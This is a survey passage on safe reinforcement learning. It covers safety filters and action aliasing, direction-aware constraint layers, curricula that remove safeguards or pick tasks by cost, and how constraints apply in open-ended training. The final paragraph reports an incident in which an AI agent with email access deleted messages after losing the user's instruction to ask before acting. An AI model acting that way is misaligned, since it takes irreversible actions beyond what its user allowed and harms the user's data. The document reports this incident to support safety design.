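A filter can slow learning even if it leaves the best policy available. Suppose a drone's safe thrust is at most 4 and the best thrust is 3. A common kind of filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so proposals of 5, 7 and 9 all become 4 and receive the same reward. The agent can't tell from these rewards that 7 is closer to the best thrust than 9.

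Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They show that its effect depends on how the learner treats the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, as in the theorem from Oh and colleagues, the learner has to estimate the value of each proposal from experience, and a perfectly accurate estimate would be the same for all proposals that have the same result. If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy network, the learner gets no signal for changing a proposal in ways that leave the result the same. The best possible return is the same in both cases, but when they trained an algorithm called TD3 on four control problems, several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge, while those with it in the environment all converged.

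The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward based on the size of the correction. If the penalty is the square of the correction, the rewards for the three thrust proposals fall by 1, 9 and 25, which gives the agent an incentive to propose thrusts closer to the safe range. With A2C, another learning algorithm, the penalty helped considerably on tasks where a pendulum or drone had to keep its balance. It slightly lowered the return on a navigation task where the shortest safe path ran close to obstacles. The penalty changes the agent's objective, so the optimality theorem does not automatically apply to the original reward.

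How a filter replaces an unsafe action also affects exploration. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that choosing the nearest safe action makes the agent try actions at the edge of the safe range far more often than those inside it. Choosing a safe action at random spreads the attempts evenly but makes it harder for the agent to repeat what already works.

### Slow exploration near a boundary

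Some safety layers also interfere with actions that are already safe. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in ATACOM, a method that adjusts a robot's actions near a boundary. ATACOM leaves movement along the boundary unchanged and shrinks movement at right angles to it. This prevents a robot from driving into a wall, but it also shrinks movement away from the wall. If the layer reduces that movement to a fifth, a robot that tries to back away by 5 cm moves only 1 cm. The robot therefore spends more of its training near the wall and takes longer to explore the rest of the room.

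This breaks the second condition for a perfect filter, since backing away is safe and should pass unchanged. Magliano and colleagues correct it by checking the direction of each action. Let $k_i(s)\le 0$ mean that the robot satisfies constraint $i$. Their method, ATACOM-DC, first cancels any movement towards the boundary that would happen without an action, such as the robot's drift. It then calculates how fast the remaining action $u$ would change the constraint:

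$$\dot c_i=\nabla k_i(s)^{\top}G(s)\,u ,$$

where $G(s)$ describes how actions move the robot. If $\dot c_i$ is positive, the action leads towards the boundary and the layer shrinks it as before. Otherwise the layer ignores that constraint. In a corner, an action that leads away from one wall and towards another is therefore subject only to the second wall's constraint. The safety guarantee is the same as for the original method, and it still requires an accurate model of the robot and its constraints.

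Magliano and colleagues tested the change in simulation with 15 seeds. A robot arm had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal, in both a full version of the task and a simpler planar one. A drone had to follow a moving target around an obstacle. ATACOM-DC learned faster than the original in every task and generally performed better by the end of training. Violations were lower or about the same, except early in training, when the robots moved around more. In the full air hockey task, faster strikes may also have caused small violations, because the model left out the arm's motor forces and low-level controller.

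Unconstrained SAC performed better than ATACOM-DC on the drone task and on one version of planar air hockey, but its final policies violated the constraints. SAC could not learn the full air hockey task at all, so the knowledge built into the constraints helped the robot learn in that task.

With the directional check, wide safety margins also reduced performance less. Magliano and colleagues varied the margin in the planar air hockey and drone tasks, with five seeds per setting, and ATACOM-DC still performed well when the robot had to stay further from the boundary.

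## Curricula and transfer under safety constraints

So far, each agent has learned one task under one set of restrictions. An agent that learns several tasks in turn starts each new one with the skills and habits it learned earlier. Those skills may help it stay within budget, but habits that suited the old restrictions may hinder it.

Ray and colleagues proposed two transfer problems for Safety Gym. In the first, the constraints change while the task stays the same. For example, a robot that has learned to reach targets among hazards now has to avoid vases too, and researchers measure how quickly it adapts. In the second, the robot keeps its constraints but gets a new task, such as pushing a box among the hazards it already avoids, and researchers mainly check whether it stays within its limits while it learns.

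The conjecture that costs transfer better than rewards matters most when the task changes. It is plausible for the cost of a single step, because a network that has learned to recognize a collision can do so in any task. But constrained learners also predict future cost, which depends on where the robot is going. A position one metre from a hazard is risky if the robot's target lies beyond the hazard, but safe if the target lies in the opposite direction. Changing the task can therefore make these predictions wrong even when every rule stays the same.

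A direct test would train one network to predict cost and another to predict reward on the same task, then compare how well each works on a new task. The experiments below instead transfer whole policies, so they are better evidence about the two transfer problems than about the conjecture. The safety filter from Oh and colleagues gives the conjecture some indirect support, because a designer can reuse the filter when only the reward changes.

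### A teacher that removes its safeguards

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) keep the task fixed and change the restrictions during training. Their method, CISR, has two learners. The student is a constrained agent that uses a multiplier method, and the teacher is a program that chooses which safeguard the student trains under. They compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle with training wheels, which keep the child upright at first but later hold the child back.

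Each safeguard, or intervention, consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for resetting the student. When the student enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it to a safe state. The student earns no reward for that step and must keep its average number of resets per episode within a limit.

The student has no accidents during training if every path to an unsafe state first passes through a trigger state. It will also stay within the original accident budget without the teacher if the rescues and accidents permitted during training add up to no more than that budget. Suppose the budget is 0.1 accidents per episode, and the supervised student has no accidents and needs at most 0.1 rescues per episode. Even if every rescue would otherwise have been an accident, the student will stay within the budget on its own.

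The teacher can find a good curriculum without knowing how to do the task. It trains a student under one sequence of interventions, measures how well the student performs after training, and tries another sequence on a new student. A student moves to the next intervention when its return is high enough and it needs few enough rescues. A curriculum with two switches has only seven adjustable settings: the three interventions, plus two thresholds for each switch. With so few settings, the teacher can find a good curriculum after training a few dozen students.

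The first test was a version of Frozen Lake, a game on a 10-by-10 grid. The student earns 6 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every other move, and falling into a lake ends the episode. One move in five slips sideways. A soft reset triggers when the student is one or two squares from a lake and returns it to where it was a step earlier. A hard reset triggers when it is one square away and returns it to the start.

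Turchetta and colleagues trained each student for 110,000 steps and then tested it without a teacher.

| Training | Success rate in the test (%) | Return in the test | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized curriculum | 96.0 | 5.37 | 0 |
| Soft reset at one square | 85.0 | 4.84 | 0 |
| Soft reset at two squares | 82.7 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Earlier curriculum method | 57.4 | 3.08 | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0.0 | −0.22 | 0 |
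| No teacher | 76.8 | 4.33 | 3,076 |

The hard reset prevented discovery when it was applied from the start of training, but it was useful later. Students that trained only under this safeguard had no accidents but never learned to reach the goal. The optimized curriculum used the hard reset only after students had learned about the goal under a soft reset.

Students that trained only under a soft reset found the goal but stopped improving too early. They had learned to recover from mistakes with help that wasn't available in the test, much like the drone that flew badly without its filter.

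The students without a teacher did worse than those under either soft reset, so supervision improved both safety and return. Turchetta and colleagues describe the unsupervised training as slow, and with more steps those students might have done as well as the others.

The table leaves out the 30 students, or 3.3 million steps, needed to train the teacher to produce the optimized curriculum. These students were safe during training, but the teacher then evaluated each one by running it without safeguards, when a poorly trained student could fail. The zeros in the table do not include those failures. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that a designer could avoid real accidents by training the teacher in a simulator and using its curriculum on a physical robot.

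The other test was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it can't sense. One intervention keeps the craft inside a narrow funnel above the pad, and the other keeps it inside a wide one. Both stabilize the craft when it reaches the funnel's edge. The best curriculum started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one. Each student trained for 1.5 million steps.

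| Training | Success rate in the test (%) | Return in the test | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized curriculum | 89.2 | 236.1 | 1.7 |
| Wide funnel | 79.2 | 199.5 | 3.5 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.7 | 187.2 | 0.9 |
| No teacher | 88.5 | 225.1 | 1,251 |

The curriculum reduced training failures by a factor of about 700 without reducing return. Using either funnel alone reduced return. The narrow funnel made learning fast but kept students from experiencing much of the environment, while the wide funnel made exploration harder and slowed learning.

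Turchetta and colleagues then used the same curriculum to train different students. Students with noisy sensors succeeded in 83.4 per cent of test landings, compared with 86.0 per cent for those trained without a teacher. Students with a smaller network succeeded in 92.1 per cent with the curriculum and 94.5 per cent without a teacher. Both groups trained with the curriculum had fewer than three training failures on average, while the unsupervised students had more than a thousand. A schedule of safeguards can therefore work for learners it wasn't designed for, which is a different kind of transfer from the one in the Safety Gym conjecture.

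Fewer accidents during training may not mean fewer overall. In one set of tests, students from the optimized curriculum failed 10.5 per cent of their landings, compared with 7.9 per cent for students without a teacher. The difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, then after about 47,000 landings the extra failures would cancel out the ones avoided in training. Anyone who plans to use an agent for years should count failures both during and after training.

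### Choosing tasks by their cost

CISR's students learn the same task throughout. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the task and leaves the hazards where they are, which is close to the transfer problem with a new task and the same constraints. In its experiments, a task is a goal position and a tolerance, which is how close the robot has to get to the goal. The designer specifies a set of target tasks, usually with goals on the far side of the hazards.

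Ordinary automatic curricula choose tasks based only on the agent's performance. CURROT, the method that Koprulu and colleagues build on, starts with tasks on which the agent already earns enough reward and gradually shifts them towards the target tasks. Because CURROT doesn't account for cost, in a maze with hazards between the start and the target area, it places goals among the hazards. The agent then either drives through the hazards or stays away and fails the task.

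Their own method, Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), adds a condition on cost. Let $q$ be the distribution from which the curriculum draws tasks, and $q^*$ the distribution of target tasks. SCG solves

$$\min_q\; W(q,q^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r(\pi,x)\ge r_0,\qquad J_c(\pi,x)\le c_0$$

for every task $x$ that $q$ can produce. The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how far the tasks in one distribution would have to move to match the other. $J_r(\pi,x)$ and $J_c(\pi,x)$ are the current policy's return and cost on task $x$, and $r_0$ and $c_0$ are thresholds. A further condition keeps new tasks close to those on which the agent has already succeeded.

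An untrained agent may not meet both thresholds on any task, so SCG works in three phases:

1. It looks for tasks on which the agent incurs little cost, until the typical cost is below $c_0$.
2. It looks for tasks on which the agent also earns a high reward, until the typical return is above $r_0$.
3. It moves towards the target tasks, keeping to both thresholds.

Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in the maze and in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where a car drives to a goal or pushes a box to it. The agents trained for 1.5 to 3 million steps with PPO-Lagrangian and a cost budget of zero. The researchers measured safety during training as the total cost above the budget.

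Whether ordinary curricula made training less safe depended on the task. In the maze, CURROT learned to reach every goal without violating constraints, but it committed many violations during training. Agents trained without a curriculum had the fewest violations there, but they did not learn the task reliably, and some may have stayed safe because they barely attempted it. In the two car tasks, training without a curriculum produced some of the highest violation totals.

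In all three tasks, SCG finished with zero cost and the highest median success rate, and it had fewer violations than any other method that matched those results. A cost-only version of CURROT was about as safe as SCG in the maze, or safer, but its success varied widely between runs. Safety alone was a poor basis for choosing what the agent should practise, as it was with the hard reset in Frozen Lake.

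Koprulu and colleagues removed parts of SCG in the box-pushing task to measure how much each phase contributed. The safety phase reduced violations but slowed learning unless they combined it with the reward phase and a gradual shift in priorities. Without the safety phase, agents reached the same median success rate, but several runs ended with an unsafe policy. The full version reached 100 per cent success first, so prioritising safety need not delay learning if the curriculum soon turns to reward.

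When Koprulu and colleagues tested individual goals with the smallest tolerance, the finished agents did well at all of them except some just beyond the hazards in the driving task. Averages over the target tasks don't show this weakness, but it could matter if a curriculum continued past those tasks and required agents to reach such goals.

The violation totals also cover only the tasks that each curriculum assigned. A curriculum that assigns easy goals can therefore have a low total while its agent is still unsafe on harder ones. When the researchers instead measured violations on the target tasks in the maze, SCG's total took longest to level off. This is acceptable if the designer can keep the agent away from the target tasks until it is ready, but that may not be possible for a robot in a public place.

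SCG does not guarantee a limit on violations, and it may need several rounds to find safe tasks if none of its initial ones are safe. It could also get stuck if every route from the easy tasks to the target leads through tasks on which a beginner's cost exceeds $c_0$. SCG would have to withhold those tasks, and the agent might never get the practice it needs to do them safely, like the rover that could not certify the gap in the unsafe strip. The box-pushing task avoids this problem because it has a safe corridor on each side of the hazards.

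In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão start with safer versions of an environment and change them in small steps, either on a fixed schedule or according to each agent's performance. Unlike CISR, their method needs no earlier students. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) generates and orders training scenarios to improve a guarantee that the agent will be safe with high probability.

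### Easier levels first, or no constraint first

An agent can also learn a task without any constraint and add the constraint later, as in the test suggested earlier for Doggo. Tomilin and colleagues tried this on four CRAX tasks. They trained PPO on the hardest level without a constraint, then started a constrained algorithm from its policy and gave it half of the usual 500 million steps. They also tried a curriculum that split the 500 million steps equally among the three difficulty levels. They compared both methods with constrained training on the hardest level from the start.

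The table gives the results, along with PPO's cost after a full training run on the hardest level. The cost budget was again 25.

| Task | Change from level 1 to level 3 | PPO's cost | Effect of the curriculum | Effect of the unconstrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker among hazards | Largest gap between hazards falls from 6 m to 2 m | 36.7 | Helped | Helped |
| Humanoid low ceiling | Height limit falls from 1.30 m to 1.00 m | 53.8 | Helped | No benefit |
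| Arm reaching | Hazards increase from 4 to 10 | 105.6 | Helped every method except PID | Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget |
| Point Goal | More hazards, some of them solid | 192.7 | No benefit | No benefit |

The walker was too cautious when it trained under the constraint from the start. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, incurred a cost of only 14.8. Agents that first trained without the constraint used more of the cost budget and earned more reward once it was applied, so training under the constraint from the start had missed better policies.

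Starting from an unconstrained policy worked best where PPO's own cost was closest to the budget. The walker had to reduce its cost by about 12, and the arm by about 80. An agent that earns much of its reward by going through hazards may have to relearn most of its behaviour once the constraint applies. Four tasks are too few to establish this pattern, but it suggests checking how far an unconstrained policy's cost is from the budget before using that policy as a starting point.

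This kind of transfer also gives up safety during the first half of training. It is useful in a simulator, or for finding out how much return is available within the budget, but it doesn't solve the problem of exploring safely.

The curriculum helped on three of the four tasks even though its agents spent only a third of their steps on the hardest level. In Point Goal, the levels may not have gone from easiest to hardest for every algorithm. When Tomilin and colleagues trained FOCOPS separately on each level, its return was about twice as high on level 2 as on level 1, which suggests that level 1 was not the easiest for it. PPO-Lagrangian's return, by contrast, fell with each level. Returns aren't strictly comparable across levels, however, because the layouts differ.

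### Tightening a limit step by step

In the humanoid task, the curriculum lowered the ceiling while the robot's goal stayed the same. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) applies this approach more generally, starting with loose constraints and gradually tightening them until they match those the agent will face when deployed.

A strict limit can leave an agent early in training with almost no successes to learn from. Suppose a language model earns reward only for correct answers that stay within a length limit. Its correct answers average 600 words, with a standard deviation of 100, and the final limit is 200. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about one correct answer in 30,000 is short enough. With an initial limit of 500 words, about one in six qualifies. The model can learn from those, and the designer can lower the limit as the model's answers get shorter.

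*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* tested its curriculum on ordinary reinforcement learning agents and on language models that solve mathematics problems. In the language models, the curriculum shortened the chains of thought, or written reasoning, that they produce before answering.

Exceeding the final limit on chain-of-thought length early in training does little harm because it only wastes computing time. If the limit is on collisions, a looser limit at the start means more collisions. CISR avoids this because its early leniency affects only what happens after a rescue. A soft reset lets the student continue from almost the same place but still keeps it out of the lake. SCG keeps the agent's budget at zero and starts with tasks where that budget is easier to meet. A designer who must avoid early accidents therefore needs either a reliable way to rescue the agent or a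 supply of safe tasks.

### The role of a fixed target

All of these curricula lead to a target chosen in advance, and most use that target to decide what the agent should do next. CISR's teacher compares curricula by how well students perform the original task after training. SCG chooses tasks closer to the target distribution. The CRAX curriculum ends at level 3, and gradual tightening ends at the limits that will apply in use.

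The target also lets researchers detect missing skills, such as reaching the goal in Frozen Lake or the goals just beyond the hazards in SCG's driving task.

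## Extending the results to open-ended curricula

An open-ended curriculum has no such target, because its tasks keep changing to suit what the agent can already do. Researchers have trained agents this way in XLand, a simulated 3D world from DeepMind, and in Kinetix, a 2D one from the University of Oxford. Neither group trained its agents under a cost budget, so we have to infer the effect of a constraint from the earlier results. Those results rest on assumptions that open-ended training may break.

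### How the tasks are chosen

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), an XLand task consists of a game that defines the goals, a world with terrain and objects, and other players. DeepMind generated every training task for its first XLand agents to be neither too hard nor too easy.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules by which objects transform one another. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. A task's rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It may get several attempts at a task, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between them. A wrong combination can destroy an object the agent needs, and then it can't succeed until the next attempt.

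The team drew a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance from more than $10^{40}$ possible ones. The pool is finite, but the agent could have practised on at most about 5 per cent of it, because it trained for 100 billion steps and each attempt lasts at least 75.

Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, so the team compared two ways of selecting useful ones. No-op filtering runs the agent and a policy that does nothing on each new task, and keeps the task only if their scores meet certain conditions. Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Once the archive is full, PLR adds a new task only if it can replace one with lower estimated regret. In an experiment with one training run per method, both produced much better agents than uniform random sampling.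 The selected tasks also grew more complex during training, although neither method explicitly selects for complexity.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, used a simpler score. In every Kinetix task, the agent controls motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the task's learnability is

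$$p(1-p).$$

Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.0475 when it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. The curriculum samples random tasks, trains the agent for a while on those with high learnability, then samples again. PLR did no better than random sampling in Kinetix, so a selection method that works in one task space may fail in another.

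Both groups measured success on tasks the agent had never trained on. The Adaptive Agents Team used 1,000 random tasks and 30 hand-made ones for a single player. Given more attempts, the agent improved its score on over 80 per cent of the random tasks. Matthews and colleagues used 74 hand-made levels. After 5 billion steps of training, their agents solved most of the small levels without any practice on them, but fewer of the medium ones. The agents improved slowly and unevenly on the large levels.

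### Whether the assumptions carry over

Constrained training assumes a cost function that counts harm correctly, and an open-ended curriculum needs one that does so in every task. Kinetix comes close to this, since touching red is bad in all of its tasks. But the level generator has already coloured the dangerous shapes, so the agent never has to work out what is dangerous. In XLand, the effect of bringing two objects together depends on the task's rules, so a cost for combining a particular pair would prevent a mistake in one task and rule out the solution in another. If a generator introduces a danger that the cost function doesn't cover, the measured cost is zero even when the agent causes harm.

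The budget raises a similar problem because XLand attempts last anywhere from 75 to 300 steps. Safety Gym's usual budget of 25 unsafe steps would let the agent be unsafe for a third of the shortest attempt and a twelfth of the longest. Spoor and colleagues recommended choosing a separate budget for each task, which nobody can do by hand for billions of tasks.

Another drawback of a single budget for the average cost over all tasks is that a change in the curriculum can put an agent over budget even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose an agent has a budget of 25 and incurs a cost of 10 on familiar tasks and 60 on new ones. If new tasks make up a fifth of its training, its average cost is 20, which is within budget. If their share rises to two fifths, the average rises to 30, which is over budget. A Lagrange multiplier would then rise and make the agent more cautious on every task, including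 those where it was already safe.

The theorems on sample complexity and safety filters also assume that the environment's rules stay fixed. A designer can sometimes meet this assumption by treating the choice of task as part of the state. Kinetix works roughly this way, since all its levels run on the same physics engine and differ only in their starting state. A perfect filter for that physics would remain valid whichever levels the curriculum chose, but an exact filter is impractical because it would have to cover every arrangement of shapes the generator can produce. The sample-complexity bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, so they become too large to be useful when the state includes billions of tasks.

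Theory about the curriculum itself has similar limits. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) treat training as a game between an agent and an adversary that chooses levels. They prove that their algorithm converges to an approximate equilibrium if it draws from a fixed, finite set of levels, so the proof doesn't cover a generator that keeps creating new ones. The algorithm also scores every level before each update, which would be impractical for XLand's 25 billion tasks.

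Methods that expand from a known safe region need a safe state or policy to start from, and in an open-ended curriculum they need one for each new task. The obvious candidate is a policy that does nothing, which both groups already run to help screen out unsuitable tasks. The same run could show whether doing nothing incurs a cost, and the generator could then discard any task in which it does. But discarding every task that begins with a car rolling towards a wall would give the agent less practice at braking in time.

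Some generators also create starting states that nobody has checked. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, which generates goals and surroundings together in a grid world. When an agent gets partway through a task, ATLAS can turn the point it reached into the start of a new task. In a physical environment, the agent could then start in a state where no filter could prevent failure.

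Lost reward is a good measure of a constraint's effect only if the constrained and unconstrained agents attempt the same tasks. In an open-ended curriculum, their training tasks soon diverge. If each curriculum selects tasks that its agent solves about half the time, both agents will have a success rate near 50 per cent even if one has learned far more. Researchers can compare the two agents on a common set of unseen tasks, but this comparison covers only the skills that those tasks require.

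One of XLand's hand-made tests revealed such a gap, even though no safety constraint was involved. Human players could solve the Spacer Tool task, which requires using one object as a tool to move another, but the agent could not. The Adaptive Agents Team notes that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. The 1,000 random test tasks would probably not have revealed the problem, because they came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

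### Restricting actions and restricting tasks

A designer can restrict what an agent does within a task or which tasks it receives. For example, a robot might practise on stairs with a filter that stops it from falling, or never practise on stairs. Budgets and filters restrict actions. Safe Curriculum Generation, from the previous section, also restricts tasks by withholding those on which the agent's cost is still too high.

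A practical advantage of restricting tasks is that a program can check each task once before training instead of checking every action. XLand's goals are statements in a formal language, and ATLAS represents a task as a short sequence of conditions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. A generator could reject any task whose description includes something forbidden.

However, an agent may cause harm while attempting a task whose description is harmless. For example, a robot that has to fetch a ball may knock someone over on the way. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in checking that a task has a solution. A task may require unlocking a door whose key exists but is out of reach, and finding out whether the key can be reached may require solving the task. Checking that a task has a safe solution is at least as hard.

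An agent can learn less when it trains on a smaller pool of tasks. The Adaptive Agents Team compared a pool of 200 million tasks with the full pool of 25 billion. Agents of the same size scored higher on unseen tasks after training with the larger pool, especially on the tasks they found hardest, and the difference was greater for larger networks. But the pools differed in size, whereas a safety rule would remove particular kinds of task. Spacer Tool, where the agent lacked a specific skill, is closer to that case.

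A restriction on actions can also change which tasks the agent receives. If an agent can solve a task only by an action that its filter blocks, its success rate on that task is zero. The task's learnability is then also zero, so the rule used in Kinetix drops it as it would an impossible task. This saves training time, but it also hides the loss of the task from anyone who looks only at the training record. The rule also drops a task that has a safe solution the agent hasn't found yet. Later sampling may bring that task back, but the agent will train on it only if practice on other tasks has raised its success rate above zero.

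Selecting tasks by regret can have the opposite effect. Monette and colleagues point out that regret is misleading when the agent cannot reduce it. If returns range from 0 to 1 but the agent cannot earn more than 0.7 on a level, its regret there may never fall below 0.3, even when it has nothing left to learn. A safety limit can cause the same problem. In the original two-route example, the best policy within the budget earns 7 and the best policy without a budget earns 10. If the curriculum measures regret against 10, the regret stays at 3 after the agent has learned everything its budget permits. The curriculum would then keep selecting the tasks on which the safety limit reduces reward the most.

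In practice, nobody knows the best possible return on each level, so curricula estimate it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe one estimate, the highest return the agent has achieved on the level so far. A single high-return run that broke the safety limit could therefore keep the estimated regret high. A designer could avoid this by counting only runs that stayed within the limit.

### Stepping stones and alternative routes

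The pessimistic argument is that a safety rule may ban a skill that many later skills depend on. The Car-Ramp level in Kinetix shows how much a small initial ability can matter. A car has to move away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents that trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. An agent that had trained on random levels reached it about 5 per cent of the time without having seen the level, and did so reliably after a little extra training.

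If a speed limit had kept that agent from learning to jump on other levels, it might have had no early successes on Car-Ramp to learn from. Matthews and colleagues did not test this. The constrained Doggo robots in Safety Gym may have had a similar problem with steering within a single task. In an open-ended curriculum, failing to learn to steer could also keep the agent from learning any later task that requires steering.

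Car-Ramp also supports the optimistic argument. Nobody designed a sequence of levels to teach the agent to jump, but it learned enough from random levels. If many tasks teach the same skill, losing some of them may not matter. But Matthews and colleagues stress that this result was exceptional. The general agent made such a difference on only 2 of the 74 hand-made levels.

ATLAS also suggests that an agent can learn the same skills from different starting tasks. One version of its curriculum started with single-step tasks in single rooms containing one object. All the complexity came from random edits, such as adding a room or another step. The resulting agents performed about as well on hand-made tests as those whose curricula drew on the full variety of tasks from the start. The limited start did little lasting harm in this case, but a permanent ban is more restrictive, because here the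 edits could eventually add the rooms and objects missing at first.

If someone has checked that the starting point is safe, a task generator can also start an agent beyond a barrier that the agent could not cross by safe steps, like the strip that stopped the rover on the grid.

Shared safety rules are another reason for optimism, because an agent that learns to avoid red shapes in one Kinetix task can use that skill in all the others. However, Matthews and colleagues mainly report solve rates, which don't distinguish touching a red shape from running out of time, so their main results can't show how well this skill transfers. Ray and colleagues warn that changing an agent's objective may cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases what the network learned earlier. An agent could also forget how to avoid a hazard this way.

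A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on alternative routes. Suppose that an agent needs ten skills in succession, and that safety rules ban each candidate skill independently with probability 0.2. If each step has only one candidate, the chance that the agent can complete the chain is

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11 .$$

If each step has three interchangeable candidates, the rules block a step only by banning all three, which has a probability of $0.2^3=0.008$. The chance of completing the chain is then

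$$(1-0.008)^{10}\approx 0.92 .$$

On average, the agent can learn 3.6 of the ten skills in the first case and 9.6 in the second.

Real safety rules are unlikely to ban skills independently. A speed limit, for instance, might rule out running, jumping and skating across a gap, removing three apparent alternatives at once. The next table shows how such correlations change the chance of completing the chain.

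| How the bans are related | One candidate per step (%) | Three candidates per step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 11 | 92 |
| The candidates at each step share one ban, independent of other steps | 11 | 11 |
| Each type of candidate is allowed or banned at all ten steps together | 80 | 99 |
| One decision allows or bans everything | 80 | 80 |

Correlation between the candidates at one step removes the benefit of having alternatives. Even if the three candidates are allowed or banned together at only half of the steps, chosen at random, the chance of completing the chain falls from 92 to 33 per cent. Correlation between steps helps, because a type of skill allowed at the first step is also allowed at every later step, so a robot that may roll but not run can roll throughout the chain.

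An open-ended curriculum continues past ten skills. If bans are independent, the agent can learn an average of 4 skills before a ban blocks it when each step has one candidate, and 124 when each has three. Every such chain of skills eventually ends unless the number of alternatives grows or someone lifts a ban. But an agent can learn many chains at once, and a block in one need not affect the rest. Whether the pessimistic or the optimistic case is more realistic depends on how many routes lead to important skills and how often one rule blocks several of them.

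### Discovering new behaviours without forbidden trials

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between creativity and control, and leave open whether anyone can resolve it. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and restricts what they share. The controlled society seems likely to make much less progress, but the free one might also discover new weapons. Neither arrangement is clearly best. The designer of an open-ended system faces a similar choice, and can influence what the system produces only indirectly, by setting incentives and conditions.

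Their examples from biology support different conclusions. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape the products of evolution afterwards. But the cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox example suggests letting a search run freely and restricting its products later, much like a rule that applies only to the final policy. This is reasonable if the search runs in a simulator, as it did in XLand and Kinetix. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks to come from transferring agents from simulation to the real world.

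They also propose a problem called selective discovery, which is to find desirable solutions without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. In the simpler of their two benchmarks, a search has to discover as many new policies as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall. The other uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution it has found for each of many categories. The search is told which categories are desirable and which are forbidden, and it has to reach a high score in every desirable category without ever discovering a high-scoring solution in a forbidden one.

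Selective discovery would measure lost behaviours more directly than a comparison of rewards does. To isolate the effect of the ban, researchers would also need to run an unrestricted search for the same number of trials and count only its safe discoveries. If it found 500 safe behaviours and the restricted search found 400 of them, the ban kept the restricted search from finding at least some of the other 100, unless it missed them by chance. A count also weighs all behaviours equally, though a hundred slightly different ways of turning on the spot may be worth less than one way of climbing stairs.

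The search also needs some way to predict a crash before it happens, and that prediction could itself be too cautious.

Some experiments from earlier sections come close to this test. SafeMDP mapped most of the terrain it could safely reach, and the first phase of ActSafe amounts to constrained curiosity. Both avoided unsafe outcomes in small simulations, although ActSafe earned less reward than OPAX, which had no safety limit. But these experiments measured terrain covered, cost and reward, not the number of different behaviours, and their tasks did not change during training.

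Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest running an open-ended search for a fixed time and then copying it into several runs with different random seeds, to see how far the runs diverge. Researchers could use this design to study constraints by adding a safety limit to half of the copies. If nearly all the unrestricted copies learned to climb and none of the restricted ones did, the limit would probably be the cause of the difference. If a few copies of each kind learned to climb, chance would be a better explanation. This comparison would be fairer than one between two separately trained agents because all the copies share their early training.

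### Proposed constraints for open-ended systems

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are novel to an observer but that the observer can learn to predict better by studying more of them. They are mainly concerned with agents built on language models. They argue that constraints can become outdated as an agent gains skills and its surroundings change, so a safety check that was once adequate may not remain so.

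One of their proposals is to limit exploration to a small distance from behaviours already known to be safe. A system could enforce this with the Gaussian-process estimates and filters from earlier sections, or use a language model to judge risk where nobody can write a formula for it. If the set of known safe behaviours stays fixed, the agent will eventually run out of new behaviours to try. Exploration can continue if the set grows as the agent verifies new behaviours, but it may stop at the same kind of barrier that stopped the rover on the grid.

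Another proposal is a budget on complexity or novelty, which limits how much one product may differ from the last so that human overseers can keep up. Like the trust region in CPO, this budget would mostly delay discoveries on its own, but combined with a safety limit it could prevent some altogether.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest fixed rules that a system must never break, stated as general principles that a language model applies to each new situation. This helps cover unforeseen tasks. But if the model wrongly classifies a safe behaviour as forbidden, the agent loses that behaviour, just as it would with an over-cautious filter.

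Where a system stores its rules also matters. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to a user's email, began deleting messages. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost this instruction when its software condensed its working memory. A separate filter that blocked unconfirmed deletions would not have depended on the agent's memory.

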